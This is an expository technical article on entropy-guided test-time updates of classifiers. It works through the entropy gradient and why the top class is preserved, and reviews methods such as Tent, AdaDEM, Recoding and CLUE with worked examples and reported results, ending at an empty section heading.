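# Entropy-guided test-time updates of a classifier's representation, and when low entropy signals a correct prediction

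## What does predictive entropy measure, and what can be updated at test time?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Training fits the function to labelled examples, and the function usually stays fixed afterwards. A *test-time update* is any change made after training, without a label, to the input, the network's internal representation of the input, or the network's parameters in order to alter a prediction.

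A test-time update needs an objective that can be computed without labels. One common choice is *predictive entropy*, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Lowering the entropy makes the prediction more certain, but it makes the prediction better only where more certain predictions are more likely to be correct.

### From a photograph to an entropy

Take a classifier with four classes (cat, dog, deer, frog) and a photograph of a cat. The photograph enters as an array of pixel values. The encoder, which is the first and largest part of the network, passes the array through a series of layers and produces a vector of numbers called the *latent code*: the internal activations that represent this one image. In a generative model, which produces images instead of labels, the hidden variables behind an image are also a latent code. The last layer of the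 classifier turns the code into four scores, the *logits*, one per class. A logit can be any real number. The *softmax* function converts the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose the logits for cat, dog, deer and frog are 4, 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 1 and 1, which add up to 64. Dividing by 64 gives probabilities of 0.85 for cat, 0.12 for dog and a little under 0.02 each for deer and frog, so the classifier predicts cat.

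Logits can also be computed by comparing vectors, without an ordinary final layer. *TOMCAT* (Yan and Feng, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. One encoder turns the photograph into a vector, and another turns each class name into a vector called the class's prototype. The logit for a class is the cosine similarity between the photograph's vector and the class's prototype, divided by a constant called the temperature. The softmax and all later steps are the same as with an ordinary final layer.

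The entropy of the resulting distribution is

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

and with natural logarithms the four-class example gives these values:

| Prediction | Cat | Dog | Deer | Frog | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Split between two classes | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.39 for four classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. An entropy of 1 is therefore a fairly undecided prediction with four classes but a rather sharp one with a thousand.

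The entropy formula does not include the true label. If the probabilities for cat and frog are swapped, so that frog gets 0.97, the entropy is still 0.17 but the prediction is wrong. A wrong prediction with low entropy is a *confident error*, and entropy alone cannot distinguish it from a correct prediction with equally low entropy.

Entropy also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling the example's logits from 4, 2, 0, 0 to 8, 4, 0, 0 lowers the entropy from 0.51 to 0.10, without changing the ranking of the classes or adding evidence about the photograph. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) warns that large networks trained to lower entropy can become very confident just by producing large logits. Entropy does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated probability and observed accuracy, such as being right on 97 of 100 predictions made with probability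 0.97.

A single pass through one network can give a sharp distribution that a slightly different network would not. Several procedures therefore average multiple predictions and take the entropy of the average. *Dropout* is a training technique that sets a random selection of activations to zero at each step. Dropout sampling leaves it on at test time, so repeated passes of the same photograph give different predictions. An *ensemble* classifies the photograph with several separately trained networks. Changing the input can also vary the predictions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MEMO, which averages predictions over altered copies of one image and then minimises the entropy of the average.

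Averaging predictions before computing entropy gives a different result from averaging their entropies. If one network puts 0.97 on cat and another puts 0.97 on dog, each prediction has an entropy of 0.17, but the average of the two predictions is the split row of the table, with an entropy of 0.79. Averaging the predictions first therefore reveals the disagreement, but it doesn't help with an error that all the predictions share. Niu and colleagues note this weakness in methods that build a consensus from several views.

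### What an update can change

A test-time method can update the values at any stage between the pixels and the softmax, or the parameters that connect the stages. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute the gradient of the entropy at test time. This gradient measures how fast the entropy would change if each value increased. *Entropy minimisation* takes small steps against the gradient. Methods differ in which values they update and how long the changes last.

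An update to the input changes pixel values but not the classifier, so a bad update can spoil at most one prediction. However, the optimisation must be repeated for every image, and Niu and colleagues caution that methods which restore a corrupted input may remove content that the task depends on.

A change to a latent code also lasts for only one image, because the network computes a new code for each image. The update starts partway through the network and involves only the layers after that point. Activations change whenever a network runs, but Niu and colleagues count a change as a test-time update only if it is made by explicit optimisation or otherwise in response to a signal from the test data.

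The logits are the last stage before the softmax, and changing them directly for one image is the least informative option. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tent* that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the most probable class. This raises the stated confidence without changing the predicted class. The change also applies only to that image. A correction that a method learns once and applies to the logits of every image, such as a new temperature, belongs with the shared parameters.

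Shared parameters are the encoder's weights, or a small subset of them, that process every input. A change to them persists across inputs. Tent, for example, adjusts the scales and shifts in a network's normalisation layers after each batch of images, so by default the change first affects the next batch. Yan and Feng keep CLIP's weights fixed and learn an offset for each class prototype, which starts at zero and accumulates over the stream of test images. They also store up to three low-entropy images per class and build further prototypes from them. This memory also persists across inputs, as a shared parameter does.

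Parameter updates need not persist, however, because a designer can restore the original parameters. MEMO adapts all of a network's parameters to one image and commonly resets them before the next, so its effect is as brief as that of an input update. Niu and colleagues therefore treat how much data informs an update and how long the update is kept as independent questions. Keeping an update lets later inputs benefit from earlier ones, but it also lets an early mistake affect everything that follows. Niu and colleagues advise choosing the smallest set of adjustable values that can capture the expected shift.

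### Shifted inputs and attacked inputs

Much of the interest in test-time updates comes from *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when fog covers a road or a hospital buys a new scanner. Under *label shift*, class frequencies change, as when a disease becomes more common. *Test-time adaptation* means updating a trained model on unlabelled test inputs to cope with such shifts.

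The standard benchmarks test models under covariate shift. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the validation images of ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so the 50,000 validation images yield 3.75 million test images. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The protocol forbids training on the corruptions, so the benchmarks measure how well a model performs on corruptions it has not seen. Without adaptation, a 26-layer network tested by Wang and colleagues misclassified 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity.

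An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier fail. The attacker can use the classifier's gradients to compute it, whereas corruptions such as snow do not depend on the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, which is average accuracy over a range of such corruptions, from adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst perturbation within a size limit. The usual measure of adversarial robustness is *robust accuracy*, the accuracy on inputs that an attacker has perturbed within a stated limit.

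### Why low entropy might signal a correct answer

All these methods rely on the assumption that low-entropy predictions are usually correct. Wang and colleagues chose entropy as their objective partly because error rates on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100 were lower where entropy was lower. The reasoning behind the assumption predates test-time adaptation and comes from semi-supervised learning, where a training set has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and the difficulty is explaining how the unlabelled ones could help.

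The chapter *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) gives the classic answer, the *cluster assumption* that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. (*Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* credits the proposal to Seeger.) A class may occupy several clusters, but a cluster should rarely contain two classes. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through a region with few data points, because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. In the chapter's example, a handwritten figure exactly on the boundary between "0" and "1" would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

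In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio turned this idea into a training objective. The classifier is trained to maximise its fit to the labelled examples minus a weight λ times the entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled ones. If its probabilities change gradually from one class to the other, every point close to the boundary has high entropy, so the penalty is much larger when the boundary passes through a dense group of unlabelled points than when it lies in a gap.

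This argument depends on the classifier's probabilities changing gradually. A classifier whose probabilities jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring points can have almost no entropy on any of them, wherever its boundary lies. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore constrain the classifier to be smooth. The large logits from the earlier example have the same effect in a modern network, and they may help explain why, as of 2020, *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* rated entropy minimisation as uncompetitive when used alone but useful when combined with other techniques.

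Grandvalet and Bengio drew artificial data from two clusters in 50 dimensions, one per class, and varied how far the clusters overlapped. Averaged over 75 settings, the entropy term reduced the error modestly, from 14.9% to 14.1%, where knowing every label would have given 10.4%. Unlabelled points helped most where the classes overlapped least. They then broke the cluster assumption by assigning labels so that the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster. The error was almost the same as with labelled data alone, because cross-validation, which tries out settings on held-back labelled examples, had chosen a λ close to zero. A larger λ should have raised the error by pushing the boundary into the gap between the clusters.

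A test-time update lacks this protection. Without labelled test examples, we can't check whether the clusters match the classes, and the objective has no labelled term to hold the boundary in place as the entropy falls. Only what the network learned in training ties its predictions to the right answers, and the training data may differ from the test data.

The original argument for minimizing entropy applies even less directly to updates of a single input or latent code. The cluster assumption gives a reason to move a decision boundary away from many points, but when the weights are fixed, the update moves one point instead of the boundary. This helps only if lowering the entropy moves the point to the region of the image's own class, which is a stronger requirement than having gaps between the clusters.

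## Which way does the entropy gradient move a prediction?

Whether entropy minimisation changes pixels, a latent code or weights, backpropagation starts at the entropy and goes through the softmax to the logits, then passes their gradient on to whatever the method can change. If a method could change the logits directly, the predicted class would never change, and its lead would only grow. A different prediction has to come from the rest of the network, which rescales and mixes the logit gradient before it takes effect.

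### The gradient at the logits

Raising the logit z_j raises the probability of class j and lowers all the others. The softmax fixes the rates:

∂p_i/∂z_j = p_i(δ_ij − p_j)

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. The entropy changes with each probability at the rate ∂H/∂p_i = −(log p_i + 1). The chain rule multiplies the two rates and adds up over the classes:

∂H/∂z_j = −Σ_i (log p_i + 1) p_i (δ_ij − p_j)

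= −p_j(log p_j + 1) + p_j Σ_i p_i(log p_i + 1)

= −p_j(log p_j + 1) + p_j(1 − H)

= −p_j(log p_j + H)

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *STAG*, and *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) arrives at the same formula.

A descent step of size η on the entropy H adds η p_j(log p_j + H) to each logit, so a logit rises when p_j is greater than e^(−H). Since e^H is the effective number of classes (a prediction split evenly over three classes has e^H = 3), this means a logit rises when its class has more than an even share of the probability among that many classes. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) point out in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* that several classes can pass this threshold at once.

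In terms of logits, the bracket simplifies to log p_j + H = z_j − z̄, where z̄ = Σ_k p_k z_k is the probability-weighted average logit. The update raises logits above this average and lowers those below it.

*Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) writes the gradient as a sum over pairs of classes, −Σ_k p_j p_k log(p_j/p_k). In every pair, descent raises the more probable class's logit and lowers the less probable class's logit by the same amount, so the changes to the logits add up to zero.

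Take a photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for deer. The average logit is 1.575, and one descent step of size 1 has this effect:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Change in logit | +0.283 | −0.141 | −0.142 |
| Logit after | 2.283 | 0.859 | −0.142 |
| Probability after | 0.752 | 0.181 | 0.067 |

The entropy falls from 0.832 to 0.704, a drop of 0.128. The first-order estimate from the gradient is a drop of 0.120, the sum of the gradient's squared entries. The difference comes from curvature, which a first-order estimate does not include.

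Whether the step helped depends on which animal is in the photograph. The log loss, −log p for the true class, measures how bad a prediction is. The same step lowers the log loss from 0.41 to 0.28 if the animal is a cat, but raises it from 1.41 to 1.71 if it is a dog.

Dog and deer get almost the same push, although dog is nearly three times as probable. The push is the product of p_j and the distance of the class's logit from the average. A less probable class lies further below the average, but its smaller p_j reduces the push. The downward push is strongest at p_j = e^(−(H+1)), which is 0.16 here, and approaches zero for very improbable classes.

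### Where the gradient vanishes

The gradient is zero at the uniform distribution, where every class has log p_j = −H. It also approaches zero as the prediction approaches certainty, because log p_j and H both go to zero for the predicted class, and p_j goes to zero for every other class. So entropy minimisation barely moves a prediction that is uniform or almost certain.

With two classes, the whole curve fits in one expression. Only the gap between the two logits matters, so let z be that gap and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability of the first class. Then dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) = −z and dp/dz = p(1 − p), which gives

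dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

| Logit gap z | Probability of the leader | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 1.54 | 0.824 | 0.224 (maximum) |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

The expression changes sign with z, so descent widens the gap on whichever side of zero it starts, right or wrong.

With more than two classes, the gradient can also be small at a tie. Suppose a prediction gives 0.49 to cat, 0.49 to dog and 0.01 each to deer and frog. A step of size 1 raises the logits of cat and dog by 0.038 each and lowers those of deer and frog by the same amount. This shifts probability away from deer and frog but doesn't help decide between cat and dog. *Local Margin Restoration* makes the related criticism that the entropy gradient acts on all the classes, so it sharpens the whole distribution when the difficulty may be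 the narrow margin between the top classes.

Ma, Li and Xiang, in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trace the vanishing gradient to two opposing terms inside the entropy. Substituting the softmax into the definition gives

H = −Σ_i p_i z_i + log Σ_i exp(z_i)

Descending the first term alone would add p_i(z_i − z̄ + 1) to each logit per unit of step size, which favours the classes that are already probable. Descending the second term subtracts p_i from each logit, which penalises the same classes. Ma and colleagues call the first term the "cluster aggregation driving factor" and the second the "gradient mitigation calibrator". In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the first term raises the logit for cat by 0.948 and the second lowers it by 0.665, which gives the net increase of 0.283 in the table. When the prediction is nearly certain, the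 two changes almost cancel.

Ma and colleagues call this cancellation "reward collapse" and regard it as a defect, because the most certain images, which they take to be the most reliable, contribute least to learning. They tested changes to Tent's objective on ImageNet-C at its highest severity, one corruption type at a time:

| Objective | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.5% | 38.8% |
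| Ordinary entropy | 40.0% | 53.1% |
| First term only | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| Entropy with normalised gradient | 43.7% | 54.0% |
| Entropy with running-average penalty | 44.4% | 58.1% |
| Both changes (AdaDEM) | 44.8% | 61.5% |

Removing the second term slightly improved the convolutional network ResNet-50 but made the transformer ViT-B/16 4.5 points worse, so the penalty can help. AdaDEM, the method Ma and colleagues propose, keeps a penalty but bases it on a running average of past predictions of the same class. It also divides each image's gradient by the total size of the first term's push, so that images the model is confident about count for more.

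Only the normalisation addresses the vanishing gradient directly. By itself it added 3.7 points on ResNet-50 but just 0.9 on the transformer, where the running average added 5.0. The running average targets a different problem, the tendency of entropy minimisation to drift towards a few easy classes. The results therefore support AdaDEM as a whole more strongly than the claim that vanishing gradients were the main problem. Normalising the gradient also gives confident errors the same extra weight as confident correct predictions.

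An earlier remedy replaced the entropy altogether. *Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) uses a loss from Mummadi and colleagues, −log(p_m/(1 − p_m)), where m is the predicted class. Its derivative with respect to z_m is −1 at every level of confidence, so predictions made with probability 0.51 and 0.999 get the same push. The loss therefore lacks the one property of the entropy gradient that protects undecided predictions from a strong push in an arbitrary direction.

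A small gradient can still produce a large step. Some methods adapt to one image at a time with the Adam optimiser and reset it before each image. Sukumar and Thayasiyam note that Adam's first step after a reset uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. An image for which the model gives the classes nearly equal probabilities therefore gets as large an update as any other, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

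### Why the top class stays on top

Wang and colleagues note that a single prediction's entropy has a trivial minimum, where all the probability is on the most probable class. This suggests that minimizing entropy by gradient descent on the logits never changes the predicted class, which can be proved in two steps.

First, the top class never falls, because log p_m + H ≥ 0 for the most probable class m. The entropy H is the probability-weighted average of −log p_c over the classes, and an average can't be smaller than its smallest value. Here the smallest value is −log p_m, so H ≥ −log p_m.

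Second, no other class gets a larger push than the top class. With H held at its current value, the push f(p) = p(log p + H) has slope log p + H + 1 in p. This slope is positive wherever p is at least e^(−H), so in that range a more probable class gets a larger push. Below e^(−H) the push is negative, so it is smaller than the top class's push, which is zero or more. The top class's lead over each other class can therefore only grow or stay the same.

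A single step of any size leaves the top class unchanged, and applying the argument again after each step extends the result to any number of steps. Two classes tied for the top move by the same amount and stay tied. Sukumar and Thayasiyam, who credit the result to a 2024 paper by Farina and colleagues, ran a numerical check in which the top class never changed in 3,000 steps.

An earlier proof in *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) shows that descent can increase the largest probability, but assumes that all the other probabilities fall when the largest one rises. This assumption fails, for example, when the probabilities are 0.46 for cat, 0.44 for dog and 0.10 for deer. The entropy is 0.949, so the threshold e^(−H) is 0.387, and both cat and dog are above it. A step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to 0.474, 0.443 and 0.083, so dog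 rises along with cat. The proof's conclusion about the largest probability still holds, because the top logit rises the most.

Favouring the top class is a mistake when an image contains several things, such as a cat on a sofa. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* treats the top k logits as equal when it computes the entropy, so descent raises all k together.

### Passing the gradient to a latent code

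In practice the update changes something further back, and the simplest case is the latent code h that feeds a linear final layer:

z = Wh + b

Each row of W is a vector w_j that belongs to one class, and the logit for the class is the dot product of w_j with the code, plus a constant. Write g for the gradient at the logits. The gradient at the code is then Wᵀg = Σ_j g_j w_j, a mixture of all the class vectors. One descent step moves the code by −ηWᵀg, and the logits respond by

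Δz = −η WWᵀ g

A direct step on the logits would change them by −ηg, while a step on the representation changes them by −ηWWᵀg, where the entries of WWᵀ are the dot products between pairs of class vectors. A small step still lowers the entropy, since the first-order change is −η|Wᵀg|², which cannot be positive. But the proof that the top class stays on top no longer applies, because it depends on the top logit moving the most, and WWᵀ can change how far each logit moves.

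Return to the photograph with 0.46 on cat, 0.44 on dog and 0.10 on deer. Suppose that the three class vectors are at right angles and that cat's has length 1, dog's has length 3 and deer's has length 1. WWᵀ then has 1, 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With a step size of 0.2:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.100 |
| Push on the logit, −g | +0.079 | +0.056 | −0.135 |
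| Squared length of class vector | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Change in logit | +0.016 | +0.101 | −0.027 |
| Probability after | 0.444 | 0.463 | 0.093 |

The entropy falls from 0.949 to 0.937, as intended, but the answer changes from cat to dog. The gradient pushed the cat logit harder than the dog logit, but dog overtook cat because its vector is longer. Length affects the update in two ways. A longer vector moves the code further in its own direction, and the same movement of the code then changes a longer vector's logit by more.

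This update corrects the prediction if the photograph shows a dog, but makes a correct prediction wrong if it shows a cat. The lengths of the class vectors were fixed before the classifier received the photograph, so they provide no evidence about whether the update helped.

The example exaggerates the lengths to make the flip easy to see, but cat's lead over dog starts to shrink once dog's vector is about 19% longer than cat's. The lead can also shrink when all three vectors have length 1. If cat's vector has a cosine similarity of more than about 0.17 with deer's, lowering deer's score also lowers cat's enough for dog to gain on it. This can still happen in CLIP, because its cosine similarities only remove differences in length between the class prototypes, which can still point in similar directions.

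It is unclear whether these effects between classes are useful or harmful. Shin and colleagues use entropy gradients computed from the class vectors as reference directions for adaptation. For each class, they keep only the part of the gradient along that class's own vector, to filter out interference from the other classes. When they added this to Tent on images with Gaussian noise, accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 49.2% using unfiltered gradients and 42.2% without reference directions. When they weighted the classes by probability instead of using only the predicted class, unfiltered gradients did much worse than filtered ones with Tent but slightly better with three other base methods, so removing the interference does not always help.

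In *Recoding latent sentence representations* (2019), Ulmer corrected the hidden activations of a recurrent language model, which reads a text one word at a time, using gradients from either the prediction error or the model's own uncertainty. The corrections brought only minor improvements.

### Other ways the answer can change

Most latent codes pass through several nonlinear layers before they become logits. For these codes, the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the updated values, replaces W, and the logits move by about −ηJJᵀg. Unlike W, J changes during the update, so this approximation is accurate only for small steps.

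Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured how far JJᵀ departs from a simple rescaling in CLIP, for a method that tunes the 2,048 numbers of a text prompt. They compared the direction in which the entropy gradient pushed each of 96 logits with the direction in which the logit actually moved. The two agreed 61.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. JJᵀ was also far from constant, changing by 1.75 times its original magnitude after one step of the usual size. So the formula for ∂H/∂z_j does not reliably predict which logits will rise in a deep network. But where the gradient at the logits is exactly zero, the gradient for pixels, codes and weights is also zero, because J multiplies the logit gradient.

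An added loss term can change which way a prediction moves, even when the update acts directly on the logits. Ma and colleagues describe methods that minimise the entropy of each prediction and add a term that maximises the entropy of the average prediction over many images, to keep the network from giving them all the same class. If the network currently predicts "cat" for most of a batch, the added term lowers the cat logit on the undecided images, possibly by more than the ordinary entropy term raises it.

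Averaging over augmented views, such as different crops of one photograph, has a less obvious effect. Let p̄ be the average prediction over N views. Sukumar and Thayasiyam show that the gradient of its entropy with respect to the logit of class c in view v is

∂H(p̄)/∂z_vc = −(1/N) Σ_k p_vc p_vk log(p̄_c/p̄_k)

For each pair of classes, the average decides which one to push up, but the view responds only if it gives some probability to both. A view that has all its probability on one class does not respond at all. An average can therefore change its answer in the following way (the zeros and ones are rounded):

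| | Cat | Dog | Deer | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| View 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 |
| View 3 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Average before | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Average after a step of size 1 | 0.333 | 0.345 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

The average assigns more probability to dog than to deer or frog, so the step pushes views 2 and 3 towards dog. View 1 predicts cat with certainty and does not change. The entropy of the average falls from 1.334 to 1.321, and the answer changes from cat to dog.

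A lower entropy of the average also doesn't mean that the views agree more. Sukumar and Thayasiyam constructed a descent step that lowered the entropy but increased the disagreement between the views. In their experiments on CLIP, though, the gradient step had little effect. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, choosing which views to average contributed 18.94 percentage points of accuracy and the gradient step contributed −0.03. This may be because these methods keep the lowest-entropy views, which by the formula respond least to the gradient.

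Updating shared parameters on one photograph can change the prediction for another. Suppose a method updates the class vectors in W but not the codes. The gradient for class j's vector is g_j h, so a step computed on a photograph with code h changes the class-j logit of a different photograph, with code h′, by −ηg_j(h · h′). Since g_j doesn't depend on the second photograph, the step can change that photograph's top class.

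*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) works out when such an update does damage in a two-class linear model. An update on one input moves every other input's logit towards the class predicted for the first, in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs' features. The average logits of the two classes therefore move closer together whenever the first input's features resemble the opposite class's average more than the predicted class's.

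## How are inputs and latent codes updated while the weights stay fixed?

Updating one photograph's pixels or latent code cannot affect predictions for other photographs in this way, but there is no label and usually no other images to guide the update. Any protection against making a wrong answer more certain must therefore come from limits on how the input or code can change.

Three methods limit these updates differently. Ulmer's *Recoding* takes a gradient step on a language model's hidden state after each word and limits only the size of the step. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), which searches the latent space of a separate generative model and penalises distance from the original input. ELaTTA, from *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (Luo, Liu and colleagues,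 2026), shifts an image's latent code along a few directions chosen in advance and needs no gradients.

| | Recoding | CLUE | ELaTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Hidden state, at every word | Code of a separate generative model | 16 coefficients that shift the classifier's latent code |
| Objective | Entropy of averaged dropout predictions | Entropy plus distance from the original | Entropy |
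| Limit on the update | Step size | Decoder and distance penalty | Fixed directions and number of search rounds |
| Cost | At least 6 times slower than the plain model | Up to 35 gradient steps through two networks | One pass through the encoder, about 100 through the final layer |

### Recoding a language model at every word

A recurrent language model computes a new hidden state h after each word and uses it to compute a probability for every possible next word. An early misreading stays in the hidden state and can spoil later predictions. Ulmer's example is the garden-path sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which readers take "raced" for the main verb until they reach "fell", then go back and correct their reading. Recoding was an attempt to give a network a similar ability.

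At each word, the entropy version of the method works as follows:

1. It draws several random dropout masks, each of which switches off a different part of the output layer, and computes a next-word distribution with each mask.
2. It averages the distributions and takes the entropy of the average, H(p̄).
3. It changes the hidden state to h′ = h − α ∇H(p̄), where α is the step size and the gradient is with respect to h.
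4. It passes h′ on to the next word. Since no label went into the calculation, it can also recompute the current prediction from h′.

Ulmer also tried an ensemble of output layers in place of the dropout masks, and a supervised version that replaces the entropy with a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to the true next word. The supervised version doesn't recompute its current prediction after the update, because that would leak the answer, so the update can only help predict later words.

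The experiments used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of American English text, and each result is an average over four training runs. The measure was perplexity, where lower is better. It is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the true next word. A model that always divided its probability evenly among 127 words, including the true one, would have a perplexity of 127.

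| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 126.60 |
| Entropy recoding in training and testing, best result with dropout | 138.02 |
| The same network with the recoder switched off for testing | 138.01 |
| Ordinary network with the dropout recoder added for testing | 126.78 to 127.11 |
| Supervised recoding in training and testing, best result | 125.33 |

The rise in perplexity from 126.60 to 138.02 means that the geometric mean probability of the true word fell by about 8%. But this is weak evidence about test-time updates, because perplexity stayed the same when Ulmer switched the recoder off. Nearly all of the increase came from training, where the network learned worse weights with the recoder on.

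The ordinary network with a recoder added afterwards is the better test. Its perplexity rose by 0.2 to 0.5, which is small compared with the spread of about 4 between runs. Entropy recoding did not help, and perhaps it did little harm only because the steps were small. Among the fixed step sizes Ulmer tried in training, 0.001 worked best, while 5 gave a perplexity of 199.

Even supervised recoding didn't improve significantly on the ordinary network. One of Ulmer's explanations is that many errors may arise in the output layer or in the encoding of the current word, where correcting the hidden state would not fix them. If so, better uncertainty estimates would not have made the entropy version work.

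Ulmer then examined individual words in a set of 84 garden-path sentences. In the sentence about the horse, recoding at "horse" lowered the entropy but made the true word less probable, and the gap to the ordinary network widened at "barn". In another sentence, recoding at "grow" lowered the entropy and made the true word more probable, but in the plotted examples lower entropy more often came with a less probable true word. The plots don't measure how common this failure is. The plotted network was trained with the recoder and was already worse than the ordinary one. The thesis also gives the step size as 0.1 in one place and 5 in another.

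Ulmer suspects that the updates strengthened wrong predictions, since the entropy version only concentrates probability on the words that the model already rates as likely. Language modelling makes this worse because a sentence that begins "The horse" can go on in many ways, whereas a photograph of a cat has one right label. A good language model should stay uncertain about how such a sentence continues, and false certainty worsens its perplexity.

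The uncertainty estimates were also crude. Dropout applied only to the output layer, so the entropy left out any uncertainty about how the network had processed the earlier words. Applying dropout throughout the network gave far worse results in preliminary tests. The ensemble version worked best with a single member, and therefore no averaging, at a perplexity of 138.54. With 25 members, the perplexity was 215. Ulmer attributes the worse result to a shortcut in how the members were trained together.

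The step size was hard to choose because the largest step guaranteed to lower the entropy changes whenever the weights change. Ulmer tried having the network learn its step sizes and having it predict them from the hidden state, but both gave worse results than the best fixed step.

Another objection is that recoding is slower. The ordinary network processed 406 words per second, while recoding processed 67 with one dropout mask, 48 with the five masks that gave the best result, and 7 with fifty.

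### CLUE: entropy plus distance

Recoding follows the gradient wherever it leads, so it can produce hidden states that no real sentence would. A gradient step on pixels has the same problem. When Antorán and colleagues took one on an uncertain handwritten digit, the classifier's entropy was low for the resulting image, but the image was noisy and the digit was no clearer.

CLUE avoids such images by changing the code of a *variational autoencoder*, a generative model whose encoder compresses an input into a short code and whose decoder rebuilds the input from that code. The autoencoder trains on real examples, so its decoder tends to produce plausible digits even from codes that don't belong to any real digit. The classifier is a separate Bayesian neural network, which averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its weights.

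Write x(z) for the input that the decoder builds from code z, and x₀ for the original input. CLUE minimises

L(z) = H(p(x(z))) + λ ‖x(z) − x₀‖₁

where p(x(z)) is the classifier's prediction for the decoded input and the second term adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels or features. The search starts from the encoder's code for x₀. At each step it decodes the code, classifies the result and sends the gradient of L back through the classifier and the decoder to z. Antorán and colleagues ran between 3 and 35 steps and stopped early once L had nearly stopped falling. They chose λ so that the two terms had similar sizes.

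CLUE is meant to explain uncertainty. The difference between x(z) and x₀ shows which features made the classifier unsure, such as a malformed lower stroke in a digit. Antorán and colleagues ran CLUE only on roughly the most uncertain fifth of test inputs, where they would not have relied on the classifier's decision, and they did not offer the new prediction as a correction. The method has an optional penalty for changing the prediction, but they set it to zero in the main experiments, so the objective did not favour the original class or any other.

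To test whether CLUE removes real ambiguity, Antorán and colleagues needed data whose true uncertainty was known. They trained another generative model on real data and treated it as the ground truth. They then trained the classifier and the autoencoder on artificial examples from this model, and used the model to calculate how uncertain the label of any altered input really was. If an alteration only exploited a weakness in the classifier, this true uncertainty would stay high.

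Each method's score reflects how much true uncertainty it removed and how far it moved the input, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, CLUE scored 0.27 for uncertainty from overlapping classes, while a single gradient step on the pixels scored 0.68. The ranking reversed on two small tabular datasets. The gradient step scored 0.13 and CLUE 0.18 on criminal records with 7 features, and they scored 0.03 and 0.14 on wine data with 11. The decoder therefore seems to matter most when inputs have many dimensions, which give a gradient step many ways to produce unrealistic inputs.

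Antorán and colleagues also tested the explanations on machine-learning graduate students. Each student saw an input on which the classifier was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then predicted whether the classifier would be certain on a new input. Students who saw CLUE's examples were right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for examples picked by people, 62% for random examples and 53% for examples from a plain gradient step. Each version had only ten participants.

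A decoder can also lower the entropy by itself. When Antorán and colleagues passed uncertain digits through small autoencoders without any optimisation, the entropy fell significantly. A small decoder cannot reproduce an odd stroke, so the classifier receives a tidier digit than the original. Larger decoders preserved more of the uncertainty. Anyone who adapts this kind of search to change predictions should therefore compare the result with plain reconstruction, because some of the fall in entropy may come from detail that the decoder lost.

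### Several confident answers for one input

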